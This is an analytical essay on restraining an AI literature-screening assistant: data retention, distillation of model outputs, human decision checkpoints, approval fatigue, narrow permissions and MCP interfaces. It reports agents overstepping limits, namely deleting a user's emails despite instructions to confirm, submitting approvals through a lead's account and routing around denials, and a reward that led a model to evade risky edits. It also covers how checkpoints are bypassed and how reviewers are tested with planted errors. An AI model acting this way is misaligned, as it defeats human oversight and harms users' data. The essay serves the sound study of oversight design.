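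Many business customers objected. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that the rule led companies such as Microsoft to restrict internal use of the models. After discussions with more than 100 business customers, Anthropic announced a system that keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage under the customer's control. As of November 2026, Anthropic was introducing the system in phases and offering some customers zero retention in the meantime. That offer covers a customer's internal applications, but a maker selling a product built on Claude needs separate terms to extend it to its own business customers.

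OpenAI's equivalent runs automated checks across related interactions while the content stays on the customer's systems or under the customer's encryption keys. OpenAI's staff receive the category and severity of an alert but not the text. If these systems work as described, suppliers will have a much weaker case for keeping readable sequences for security reasons.

A maker's agreement with its supplier doesn't necessarily cover every user. Zed lets people connect their own subscriptions, and the provider then handles their requests under the terms of those subscriptions. A product that accepted personal Claude accounts could send its users' work into training by default, even if the maker had negotiated a ban on training. Running an open model on the maker's own servers, as Proton does, avoids the supplier, but the maker then has to operate the hardware and can choose only from models that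 developers have released.

### What outsiders can learn from the outputs

Outsiders can train their own models on a product's answers without access to its database. Training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs is called distillation, and companies often do it legitimately with their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude without permission, through over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

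The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot AI both sought Claude's abilities in coding and tool use, while DeepSeek mainly targeted reasoning and grading. About 99% of the exchanges therefore came from campaigns that at least partly targeted skills an agent needs.

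Anthropic identified the companies from technical evidence such as internet addresses and request metadata. A later advisory from three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, named the same three companies and added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China has rejected the allegations, and that foreign developers have been buying logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. A product's stored conversations can therefore be worth money to others even if its maker never trains on them.

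The campaigns to copy Claude averaged roughly 670 exchanges per account. A researcher judging 40 papers a day would reach that number in about 17 working days, so a limit on each account would not have distinguished copiers from honest users of the screening assistant. Anthropic relied on patterns across accounts to detect the copying, and one network controlled more than 20,000 accounts. A maker that keeps only request counts will probably miss such copying.

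How much copying matters depends on what the outputs contain. Someone who copied the screening assistant's outputs would get its suggestions but not the researchers' verdicts. If the assistant ran on an unmodified commercial model, the copier might as well query that model directly. But if the maker had trained its own model on researchers' corrections, anyone with an account could extract some of their expertise from the suggestions. Not training on corrections therefore also limits what outsiders can extract. The maker could also restrict bulk requests and shorten the explanations, but this would make the assistant somewhat less useful to researchers with long lists and to those who use the explanations to check a suggestion.

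### The screening assistant's records before and after

The table compares an ordinary set of records for the assistant with a restrained one. The "team's workspace" is encrypted storage that the researchers can read but the maker can't.

| Field | Before restraint | After restraint |
|---|---|---|
| User | Name, email address and university beside every verdict | Billing system only |
| Review | Permanent ID, criteria and every revision | Team's workspace |
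| Paper | Title and abstract | Team's workspace |
| Suggestion | Verdict, highlighted passages and model version | Team's workspace; the maker keeps daily totals for each model version |
| Researcher's decision | Verdict and reason, linked to the suggestion | Team's workspace; the maker keeps daily totals of agreement and disagreement |
| Navigation and timing | Every click and scroll, with its time | Average response time per day |
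| Final selection | Linked to all earlier verdicts | Team's workspace |
| Fault report | Sent automatically with the whole session | One case that the researcher chooses to send, without the review's ID or criteria; deleted after 30 days |
| Security log | Full requests, kept indefinitely | Account, login times and number of requests; deleted after 30 days |
| Permitted training | Any model | None |

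A linked sequence here means two or more verdicts from the same review, in order, with text that the maker can read. To count these sequences, we assume that each of the 5,000 users works alone on one long review and that the 30 days start on a Monday, which gives 22 working days. Each user then judges 880 papers, for a total of 4.4 million verdicts.

| Design | Linked sequences after 30 days | Verdicts in each |
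|---|---|---|
| Everything recorded | 5,000 | 880 |
| Names replaced by permanent random codes | 5,000 | 880 |
| Everything recorded, with deletion after 30 days | 5,000 | 880 |
| New random code each day, with no criteria stored | 110,000 | 40 |
| Restrained records | 0 | None |

Deletion has not yet reduced the count at this point because the oldest records are only just reaching the limit. From then on, the maker holds each user's latest 800 to 880 verdicts. If it deleted nothing, it would hold 10,400 per user after a year of steady work. Changing the random code every day shortens each sequence to 40 consecutive expert decisions, which could still be useful for training.

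The restrained design still keeps fault reports, though it keeps no sequences. If researchers reported one verdict in every thousand, the maker would receive 4,400 isolated cases in 30 days, many of them expert corrections. The small experiment by He and colleagues suggests that a collection of that size could be useful for training, so the schema needs a ban on training as well as limits on storage.

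The zero also applies only to the maker's database. A supplier that keeps data for 30 days would still hold 4.4 million abstracts and suggestions, and it could use the repeated criteria to sort them into 5,000 reviews. It would have the researchers' verdicts only if the product included earlier ones in its requests, which an engineer might well want to do because examples can improve the suggestions. The maker could instead run a small model on the researcher's computer to learn from the verdicts and reorder the list.

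## Requiring a human decision at set points

Limiting records doesn't stop a maker from letting its product take over the user's decisions. The screening assistant's maker could store no verdicts and still release an update that excludes papers without consulting anyone. Decision checkpoints can make this harder, but only if the product needs something from the person besides permission to continue.

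### Confirmation prompts and missing inputs

Many products use a confirmation prompt, where the software works out what to do and then waits for the user to click "approve". The click adds no information that the next step uses, so a programmer can replace it with an automatic "yes" and the rest of the product will run as before.

A designer can instead build a workflow whose later steps need the person's judgement as input. Suppose the screening assistant highlights relevant passages but never produces a verdict. The researcher enters "include" or "exclude" and names the criterion each excluded paper fails, and the software builds the final list and the table of exclusions from those entries. To remove this checkpoint, the maker would have to build and test a component that makes the judgement, which takes longer than changing a setting and is easier for customers and funders to notice.

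The two designs also differ when the person declines. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for another path after a user denies a request, so a refusal removes one option but the agent keeps working. By contrast, if the researcher enters no verdict on a paper, the screening of that paper stops.

By this standard, the screening assistant has a weak checkpoint. It suggests a verdict on every paper, which a developer could copy into the researcher's decision field with very little code. Showing highlights without a verdict would be a stronger restraint, though less convenient for the researcher. Even then, someone could connect a capable general model to fill in both the verdict and the reason. Requiring a human decision makes it slower and more visible to convert the assistant into an agent, but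 not impossible.

The checkpoint also has to be part of the software, because the model may not follow an instruction to ask first. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

The software must also verify that a person made the decision. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a twelve-week study of a financial-technology startup that required someone other than the author to review each change to its main code. For 71 of the 263 changes merged under that rule, the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account.

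### How people treat approval prompts

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Anthropic attributes this partly to approval fatigue, the decline in attention when people approve many actions, most of them harmless. The approval rate alone can't establish that fatigue is a cause, since a careful reviewer would also approve most harmless commands.

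Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through each session, the prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check in which a model reviews each command blocked 89% of the same commands.

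Anthropic benefits when Claude works for longer without stopping, and it published the results to justify removing the prompts. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer with a live database. But low stakes don't easily explain why testers caught fewer commands later in a session, because the stakes were the same throughout.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, provide independent evidence on how well people review finished work. They asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks each with a coding agent. The instructions warned that the visible checks covered only basic functions, and in two of the tasks the agent's code contained a defect that those checks didn't detect. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or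 5 out of 5.

Many users turn off approval prompts entirely. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but people who stay for 750 sessions may have been different from the start.

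*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Some reports involved both.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. This change of setting let the same models work without asking. It is defensible as a safety measure for an agent, since a check that blocks 89% of dangerous commands protects people better than an inattentive reviewer does. Anthropic had earlier acknowledged that the change is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. An automated check, however accurate, cannot replace a human checkpoint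 for a maker trying to keep a tool from becoming an agent, because it takes the decision away from the person.

### Which steps need a decision

People pay more attention to some decisions than to others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of requests to carry out a single action. People may reject a plan because they changed their minds and not because they reviewed it carefully, but people who reject plans this often are clearly not approving them by reflex. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents and found that 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones, while another two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also found that developers start overseeing an agent while configuring it and planning the work.

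Yan's experiment shows that reducing the number of prompts isn't enough by itself. In it, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or denied each action, and another relied on automated review. The remaining participants set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

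The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the people who wrote them blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with about 60% among those who judged every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When prompted about unrequested actions, they approved 67%, compared with 40% in the group that judged every action. Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment doesn't show why the rule-writers approved more. But it suggests that designers shouldn't leave users to choose which steps need a decision, because most will postpone the choice.

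Many designers reserve checkpoints for irreversible actions. This helps prevent accidents but does little to limit autonomy. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls made through its public API appeared irreversible, so a product that stopped only for those would leave almost every action to the agent. In the screening assistant, a researcher can reverse an exclusion at any time, yet deciding what to exclude is most of the job. A person therefore needs to set the criteria, judge each paper and approve the final list. The assistant can fetch and sort the abstracts without asking for approval.

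### Committing to a view before seeing the suggestion

A researcher who sees "exclude" before reading the abstract may look only for reasons to agree. One remedy is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people think before they can accept a suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such features with 199 online workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

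In the two ordinary designs, the AI's suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, participants answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it. Other participants had no AI. The table gives the results for identifying the ingredient.

| Result | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
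| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cohen's *d* measures effect size by dividing the difference between groups by the standard deviation, so results on different scales can be compared. By the usual rules of thumb, the effect when the AI was wrong was medium to large for answering correctly (*d* = 0.66) and small to medium for following the wrong suggestion (*d* = 0.36). Even so, participants with a forcing design did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

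Forcing barely changed the average score across all questions. Since it helped when the AI was wrong, the averages imply that it also led some people to reject good suggestions. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to think that answering first works better than waiting. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and they tended to do worse on wrong suggestions when using the designs they liked and trusted more. A maker who relies on satisfaction surveys could therefore easily remove a feature that helps users catch the AI's mistakes.

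*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to plan approval. Its 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task along with the AI's draft. Before accepting or rejecting the draft, some had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both and some did neither. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental load. Asking both questions may not have helped and may even have done harm. Participants thought the question about changing a step was more useful than the one about assumptions. More friction is therefore not always better, and users can't reliably judge which kind helps.

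Asking the researcher for a verdict first also prevents the product from treating silence as agreement, but it uses up most of the time that the suggestion might have saved. If that takes too long to do for every paper, the assistant could withhold its suggestion on four of the day's 40 papers, chosen at random, until the researcher has decided. This would keep some judgements independent and give the team a baseline to compare the rest against.

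### Reviewing singly or in batches

People who review one action at a time can miss the actions' combined effect. A researcher might have a good reason for each exclusion and not notice that together the exclusions remove every study from one country. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests a possible remedy, an interface that links each request to related earlier actions and shows their combined consequences. A plain log can contain the same facts, but it lists them by time and leaves the reviewer to connect them.

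Batches help with this, but they can also turn many decisions into one. If the assistant fills in 40 verdicts and offers an "approve all" button, the researcher becomes an approver, which is level 4 on the scale that Feng and colleagues proposed. A better design for a restrained product collects the researcher's verdict on each paper, then shows the day's exclusions grouped by criterion for a second look.

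### Who may switch the checkpoint off

Users can often turn off confirmation prompts in the middle of a task. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that run programs. GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex distinguish between approving one action and giving approval that lasts for a session or longer. This makes the choice clearer, but a tired user can still pick the longer option.

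An employer can have more control, because administrators of Claude Code can set the default for their whole organisation or turn the automated mode off. When Anthropic changed the default, users whose administrator had set one saw no change. People who had never chosen a setting were moved to the new default, so relying on Anthropic's default did not protect them from Anthropic changing it.

Individual researchers using the screening assistant should probably not be able to disable the checkpoint, because they are most tempted to do so late in a long list. The review team could decide whether to use the checkpoint before screening starts and report the choice in its published methods, where referees would see it. The maker can still remove any checkpoint in an update unless an outside commitment prevents it.

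### Whether overseeing erodes the skill to oversee

Even a checkpoint that nobody can disable depends on a person who is still able to judge. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents weakens this ability. Their position paper draws on other people's research and reports no new experiment. It starts from the "irony of automation" that Bainbridge described in 1983. The more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over.

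Mitchell and colleagues cite studies that link AI use to lost skills, weaker critical thinking and overreliance, along with early evidence of lower brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. Much of this evidence concerns people who used AI to do a task, not people who spent months reviewing an agent's work. The experiment by Buçinca and colleagues took participants about 15 minutes, so it shows poor judgement when people are given a suggestion but can't show a lasting loss of skill. A long-term loss is plausible, but testing for it would require following reviewers over time and measuring how well they work unaided.

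The paper proposes six groups of mechanisms and treats none as sufficient on its own. The table gives an example from each group and a possible version of it for the screening assistant.

| Group | Example | In the screening assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Recording one's own view first | Verdict before suggestion on some papers |
| Decision design | Approval only where an action needs human judgement | No prompts for fetching abstracts |
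| Behavioural monitoring | Planted errors, review times, rates of disagreement | One deliberately wrong suggestion a day |
| Training and exercises | Regular work without AI | One morning a month of unaided screening |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks and rotation | A limit on papers per sitting |
| Role design | Rewards for careful review | No targets for papers per hour |

Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections. The first is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. The first reply works less well for assistive tools than for agents, because assistive tools also return something to evaluate. Dissanayake and colleagues tested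 adaptation and found no link between experience with agents and fixing defects, though more skilled programmers did better. Their study had 36 participants, so it could have missed a modest benefit from experience.

Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but say that people rarely study explanations and can trust a system more just because it offers them. *To Trust or to Think* supports this, since participants using its ordinary designs followed most of the wrong suggestions despite having an explanation. Better tools also can't change the incentives in a workplace that rewards speed.

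The last objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary as developers learn to train systems to do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has demonstrated this, and that such training often relies on human ratings. If the raters are tired or overtrusting, the next model will be trained on their mistakes.

### Approvals as training data

This last reply leads to a feedback loop. A tired reviewer may approve a poor plan that an alert one might reject, because the summary reads well. If the developer counts approvals from both as successes, training favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which further weakens the next round of review. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible failure, not one they have measured. Cursor did find a similar mechanism, though, when its reward led Composer to ask questions instead of attempting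 risky edits.

A restrained maker has a different problem with approvals and rejections, which are also labelled examples. Their value to an agent developer depends partly on how predictable the answers are. If the probability of "yes" is *p*, the average information in an answer, measured in bits, is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

A user's answer carries an average of 0.19 bits of information at the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts and 0.96 bits, about five times as much, at the 61% rate for plans. The calculation assumes that every answer is sincere, but *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than the user's preference. That makes routine approvals even less informative.

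A good checkpoint therefore produces better training data than a bad one. When the researcher commits to a verdict before seeing the model's suggestion, the record contains an expert's independent judgement, that suggestion and the response to any disagreement. If the researcher also names the failed criterion, the record includes the reason. Corrections with reasons were already among the screening assistant's most valuable records, and this design would produce them routinely.

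The maker can keep the checkpoint's entries in the team's encrypted workspace. If it can't arrange this, it has to weigh the benefit of the checkpoint against the value of the labels to whoever later controls the database. Weakening the checkpoint to spoil the data would defeat the checkpoint's purpose.

### Telling whether a checkpoint still works

A checkpoint can stay in place long after people have stopped thinking about the decisions it asks them to make. Forty checks a day take 3 minutes 20 seconds at five seconds each and 20 minutes at 30 seconds each. At about 240 words a minute, a person can read 20 words in five seconds, which is roughly the title. In 30 seconds they can read 120 words, which might cover the highlighted passages but not a typical abstract. The extra 16 minutes 40 seconds a day is part of what a working checkpoint requires, and some customers will prefer a product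 that doesn't require it.

Review time is informative because careless checks tend to be short. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Clicks and keystrokes are a poor substitute for time, because participants spent more of the time on successful tasks not typing, presumably reading or thinking.

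A long review can also mean that the researcher went to make coffee, so the team should compare time with the override rate, the share of suggestions that the researcher rejects. Suppose that researchers never reject a correct suggestion. If *e* is the share of suggestions that are wrong and *c* is the share of wrong suggestions that the researcher catches, then

override rate = *e* × *c*.

A fall in the override rate could mean that the researcher has stopped checking or that the assistant has improved. Planting errors shows which, because it measures *c* directly. The team's software could take papers on which two researchers have already agreed, reverse the verdict, and show the reversed verdict to a third researcher as an ordinary suggestion. Planting one error each working day gives 22 a month. In this illustration, an attentive researcher catches 80% of errors and an inattentive one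 catches 14%, about the same as Anthropic's testers.

| Situation | Wrong suggestions | Override rate | Time per check | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive researcher | 10% | 8% | 30 seconds | About 18 of 22 |
| Inattentive researcher | 10% | 1.4% | 5 seconds | About 3 of 22 |
| Attentive researcher, better assistant | 1.75% | 1.4% | 30 seconds | About 18 of 22 |

The override rate is the same in the last two rows, but only the inattentive researcher lets most errors through. About 17 of 200 papers a week would get a wrong verdict from that researcher, compared with four from the attentive researcher using the same assistant. Twenty-two planted errors are enough to distinguish the two researchers, but not to detect a decline from 80% to 70% in the share of errors one person catches. To detect that, the team would have to combine results from several people or wait longer.

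The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or the researcher will learn to spot the fakes. The software must also reveal each one after the decision, so that no false verdict stays in the review. This feedback may also help researchers catch more errors. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants saw their results after three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, though practice could account for some of the increase. Their confidence hardly changed, so asking researchers how sure they feel would be a poor test of how well they catch errors.

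Any gain in alertness may fade quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. These samples are small, but they suggest that planting one error a day will be more useful for measuring attention than for maintaining it.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may change how they work just to score well. For example, a researcher who knows that short reviews look bad can leave the page open to make a review seem longer. An employer could also use the records of who missed which errors to decide whom to dismiss, and an agent developer could use them to find hard cases. The team can keep these records in its own workspace and send the maker only totals. If someone starts missing planted errors,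 the team can give them a break or move them to other work. The assistant can also withhold its suggestions from them until they are catching errors again.

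## Keeping permissions narrow

If a checkpoint fails or a later release removes it, the product's permissions determine what it can do. Security engineers follow the principle of least privilege, giving a program only the access its task requires. A restrained maker who does the same limits what the product can do now and avoids building connections that an agent could later use unchanged.

Agents can reuse the connections that an assistive product has made to a user's accounts. A product that links to someone's Google or Microsoft account normally uses OAuth, a protocol for sharing access without sharing a password. The user logs in with the provider and agrees to a list of permissions, and the provider gives the product a token that grants them. The provider then checks whether the token covers each request, but not whether a person or a model chose to make it. If the screening assistant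 has a token for sending email, a later release that decides for itself when to send can use the same token without a new consent screen. A maker that collects permissions it doesn't yet need has therefore already done part of the work of building an agent.

### What each limit costs the user

**Reading or writing.** One word in the name of a Microsoft permission can greatly change an app's access. Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lost in Permissions* that "User.Read" lets an app read the profile of the person who signed in, while "User.Read.All" lets it read the profiles of everyone in the organisation. "ReadWrite" in place of "Read" lets the app change the data too. A read-only assistant can find and summarise things but can't file, rename or correct them, so a researcher would have to save each article to the team's reference library by hand.

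Some platforms let users limit an app's access to part of their account. In Microsoft Teams, someone who owns two teams can give an app access to only one of them. The app then can't search the other team, so it won't notice if a colleague there has already found a missing article. Other providers don't offer a narrow option. In *OAuthHub*, Li, Tian and Jin (2026) give the example of an Uber feature that reads flight confirmations but has to request access to all of a user's Gmail messages. Their solution is a program on the user's device that fetches the data, filters it and passes on only the relevant part. In their test with 100 people, users were 56% to 78% less likely to refuse these narrower requests, so makers who request less data may gain some customers.

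An app can have access to a user's data for one session or keep standing access between sessions. Li and colleagues examined 62 apps that connect to Google accounts. Seven needed data only at installation, 36 only when the user did something, and 19 on a schedule. Most providers nevertheless let an app keep its access until the app has gone unused for six months. Agents need standing access more than assistive tools do. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation, says refresh tokens, which renew access without another login, are particularly important for agents that keep working long after the user's first request. Without standing access, users lose overnight updates and have to log in more often.

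An assistant that only drafts emails needs no email permission, because it can show the text on screen for the user to copy. The user loses automatic reminders and bulk messages, which is a real loss for a team that has to ask 60 authors for missing data.

A function that looks up an abstract can do nothing else, whereas a product that can run any code can do whatever its account and network access allow. But users of a product with fixed functions have to wait for the maker to add each new chart or file format. The market is moving toward open-ended tools. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, classified 177,436 public tools for agents and estimated their use from downloads. Tools that change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% of estimated use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of the increase came from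 general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Downloads don't show whether anyone ran the tools, so the figures are only a rough guide to what agents do.

### How much access deployed products have

Li and colleagues judged that 50 of the 62 apps they studied (81%) requested more access than they needed. They inferred the need from each app's description because they couldn't see its code. Some of the excess occurred because providers offered only broad permissions.

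Longo and colleagues found 8,232 add-ins for Microsoft 365 but could obtain both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069 apps. Many of these requested access to a whole organisation's files, chats or calendars without a clear reason. The researchers looked for apps whose permissions were unusual among apps with a similar purpose. This method can miss unnecessary permissions that are common across a whole category, and a customer can't check the other apps' permissions before installing them.

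Neither sample is specific to AI, but AI assistants can also have very broad access. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025) audits ten popular AI search assistants for the Chrome browser and describes this category of assistant as having continued access to everything a user browses.

Permissions also widen after a customer has approved a product, which is known as permission creep. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked 2,517 connectors, the add-ons that link the two assistants to other services, from mid-May to the end of June 2026. In those six weeks 931 of them (37%) changed in some way, and 21 that could previously only read gained tools for creating, editing or deleting content. The Dropbox connector changed a great deal:

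| Dropbox connector | Start of study | End of study |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 8 | 24 |
| Tools that can write | 3 | 10 |
| Tools marked as destructive | 0 | 4 |
| Permission scopes | 0 | 8 |

Slack's connector went from 1 permission scope to 34 over the same period. PromptArmor sells software that monitors such changes, and its 37% figure includes minor ones such as reworded descriptions. Its data show that permissions don't always expand. The share of tools that can write rose from 27.6% to 31.5% for ChatGPT but fell slightly for Claude, from 28.0% to 27.3%.

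*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of security threats, attributes permission creep to developers adding permissions for new features but not removing them when they retire those features. A maker can counter this by listing the feature that each permission serves and deleting the permission along with the feature. It should also ask for consent again whenever a release widens access. PromptArmor found that connector makers rarely do this. OpenAI gives customers some control by letting workspace administrators switch write actions on or off for each ChatGPT connector.

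### When other software can call the product

A product's outward interface determines which other programs can use it, so even a tool with no autonomy can become part of an agent. For example, an agent that writes whole systematic reviews might be able to send each abstract to the screening assistant and treat its suggestion as final. The assistant would still only make suggestions, but no researcher would read them.

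Companies already offer their apps' assistive AI features as tools for Claude to use. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* reviewed all 487 connectors in Claude's directory and found that 189 appeared to call a second AI service, which it attributes to this practice.

Most such connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, explain that developers previously had to write separate code to connect each AI application to each service. With MCP, the service's maker provides a server, a small program that lists the available tools with their names, descriptions and required inputs. The AI application, called the host, passes this list to its model. When the model picks a tool, the host sends the call to the server and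 returns the result to the model. Unless the host's developer adds a control, the model decides which tools to call and when.

*Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that developers download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month. Building a server can be quick when a product already has an interface for other programs. In a survey cited in *7 Common MCP Security Flaws and Vulnerabilities* (Doerrfeld, 2026), 58% of those building with MCP were wrapping an existing interface. Agents can then become a large share of a product's users. In Model Context Protocol's July 2026 release announcement, the software-monitoring company Honeycomb reports that agents make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries.

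A restrained maker can limit outside callers in four main ways.

**A closed interface** accepts requests only from the maker's own app. This is the simplest option, and it stops ordinary integrations. A computer-use agent can still open the web page and click on it as a person would, though this is slower than an integration and more likely to break when the page changes.

**Rate limits** remove much of the benefit of automation. If each account could screen at most 60 papers a day, an agent would take 67 days to screen 4,000, while a researcher who judges 40 a day would take 100. The July version of MCP puts the tool's name in a header, so the maker can count calls to each tool without reading their contents. But an agent developer can get around the limit by opening more accounts, and the limit could block an honest team that needs to screen 200 papers in a day to meet a deadline.

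**Contract terms** can depend on the caller's purpose. The maker could allow reference managers to connect but forbid any system that accepts verdicts without a person reviewing them. Companies already restrict callers by contract. For example, the blog Operated by AI reports that Anthropic changed its terms in February 2026 to bar other companies' apps from using Claude subscription logins. A ban on unattended use is harder to enforce than a ban on a type of login, because the maker sees the request but not what the caller does with the answer.

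Both rate limits and contracts require the maker to know who is calling. Dhamsania (2026) recounts in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that MCP had no rules for this at launch. It gained a framework based on OAuth in March 2025, but authorization was still optional in the November 2025 version of the specification (Model Context Protocol, *Authorization*, 2025). Doerrfeld cites a count of 5,200 open-source servers in which only 8.5% used OAuth, while 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens, which tend to last a long time.

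**Calls that require a person** are the closest match to the maker's aim. MCP supports them through a feature called elicitation. The server replies that it needs an answer, the host shows the question to its user, and the host repeats the call with the answer attached. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked how often a person has to approve a destructive call, such as one that deletes data or moves money. From a sample of 1,000 code repositories, they estimated that 90% of destructive tools had no confirmation on the server's side. Of 41 popular open-source hosts and development kits, 32 had no approval step by default, and 26 of those 32 didn't show elicitation questions by default either.

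Some servers do request confirmation before a destructive action, but their tools can often run without it. Yao and colleagues found 168 tools that used elicitation by default before such an action, and 130 of them could still run if the host couldn't pass on the request. Some of the 130 proceeded without confirmation, while the others accepted a "confirm" setting that the model could fill in itself.

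Yao and colleagues recommend changing the hosts. If every host asked for approval unless a tool's label marked it as safe, the share of host–tool pairs that run without enforced approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4% among the 25 applications they studied. This would also greatly increase the number of prompts for harmless actions, which would raise the risk of approval fatigue.

Their analysis also assumes an honest host. A maker trying to avoid helping agents can't assume this, because the agent's developer may control the host and program it to answer "yes" to every question. The screening assistant could respond to an outside call with a link to its own website, where a signed-in researcher reads the abstract and enters the verdict. This doesn't rely on the host to ask the researcher, and it makes the connection nearly useless for unattended work, as the maker intends.

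### The case for an open interface

Researchers may want to move papers from a database to the screening assistant and then to a statistics program without retyping anything. If the assistant can't connect to other software, they may choose one that can. An open standard also lets a small maker connect its assistant to many products without negotiating with each company.

Accessibility is a stronger argument. A blind researcher may depend on a screen reader, and someone who can't use a mouse may depend on voice control. Both are separate programs that need to read and operate the product. The labels that identify the "exclude" button to a screen reader can also help a computer-use agent find it. Removing them to hinder agents would shut out people who need them, so a restrained maker should keep them and accept the risk.

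Closed interfaces can also harm competition. A team that can't take its reviews elsewhere has to accept the maker's prices, and a large company that owns the email, documents and AI assistant can connect them privately while keeping rivals out. The maker can avoid much of this harm by letting researchers export their reviews in a standard file format. Someone could still give the file to an agent, but a person has to export it each time, and the team keeps control of its own work.

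Closing the interface also keeps little from agent developers if the screening assistant runs on an unmodified commercial model, but more if the maker has trained its own model or has access to a private collection of articles.

### Permissions for the screening assistant

The narrow version below keeps the assistant useful for reading and sorting papers.

| Resource | What the assistant may do | What users lose |
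|---|---|---|
| Papers in the open review | Read titles and abstracts | Search across the team's other reviews |
| Full-text articles | Open one file that the researcher selects | Having every article ready in advance |
| Suggestions | Write to a separate suggestion field | Nothing |
| Verdicts | Read only; a signed-in researcher writes them | Automatic exclusion |
| Research databases | Look up the abstract of a listed paper | Automatic updates to the search |
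| Email | Nothing | Import of new-paper alerts; messages to authors |
| Code | Run fixed functions for sorting, highlighting and export | Custom analyses |
| Calls from other software | None, apart from accessibility software | Links to other research programs |

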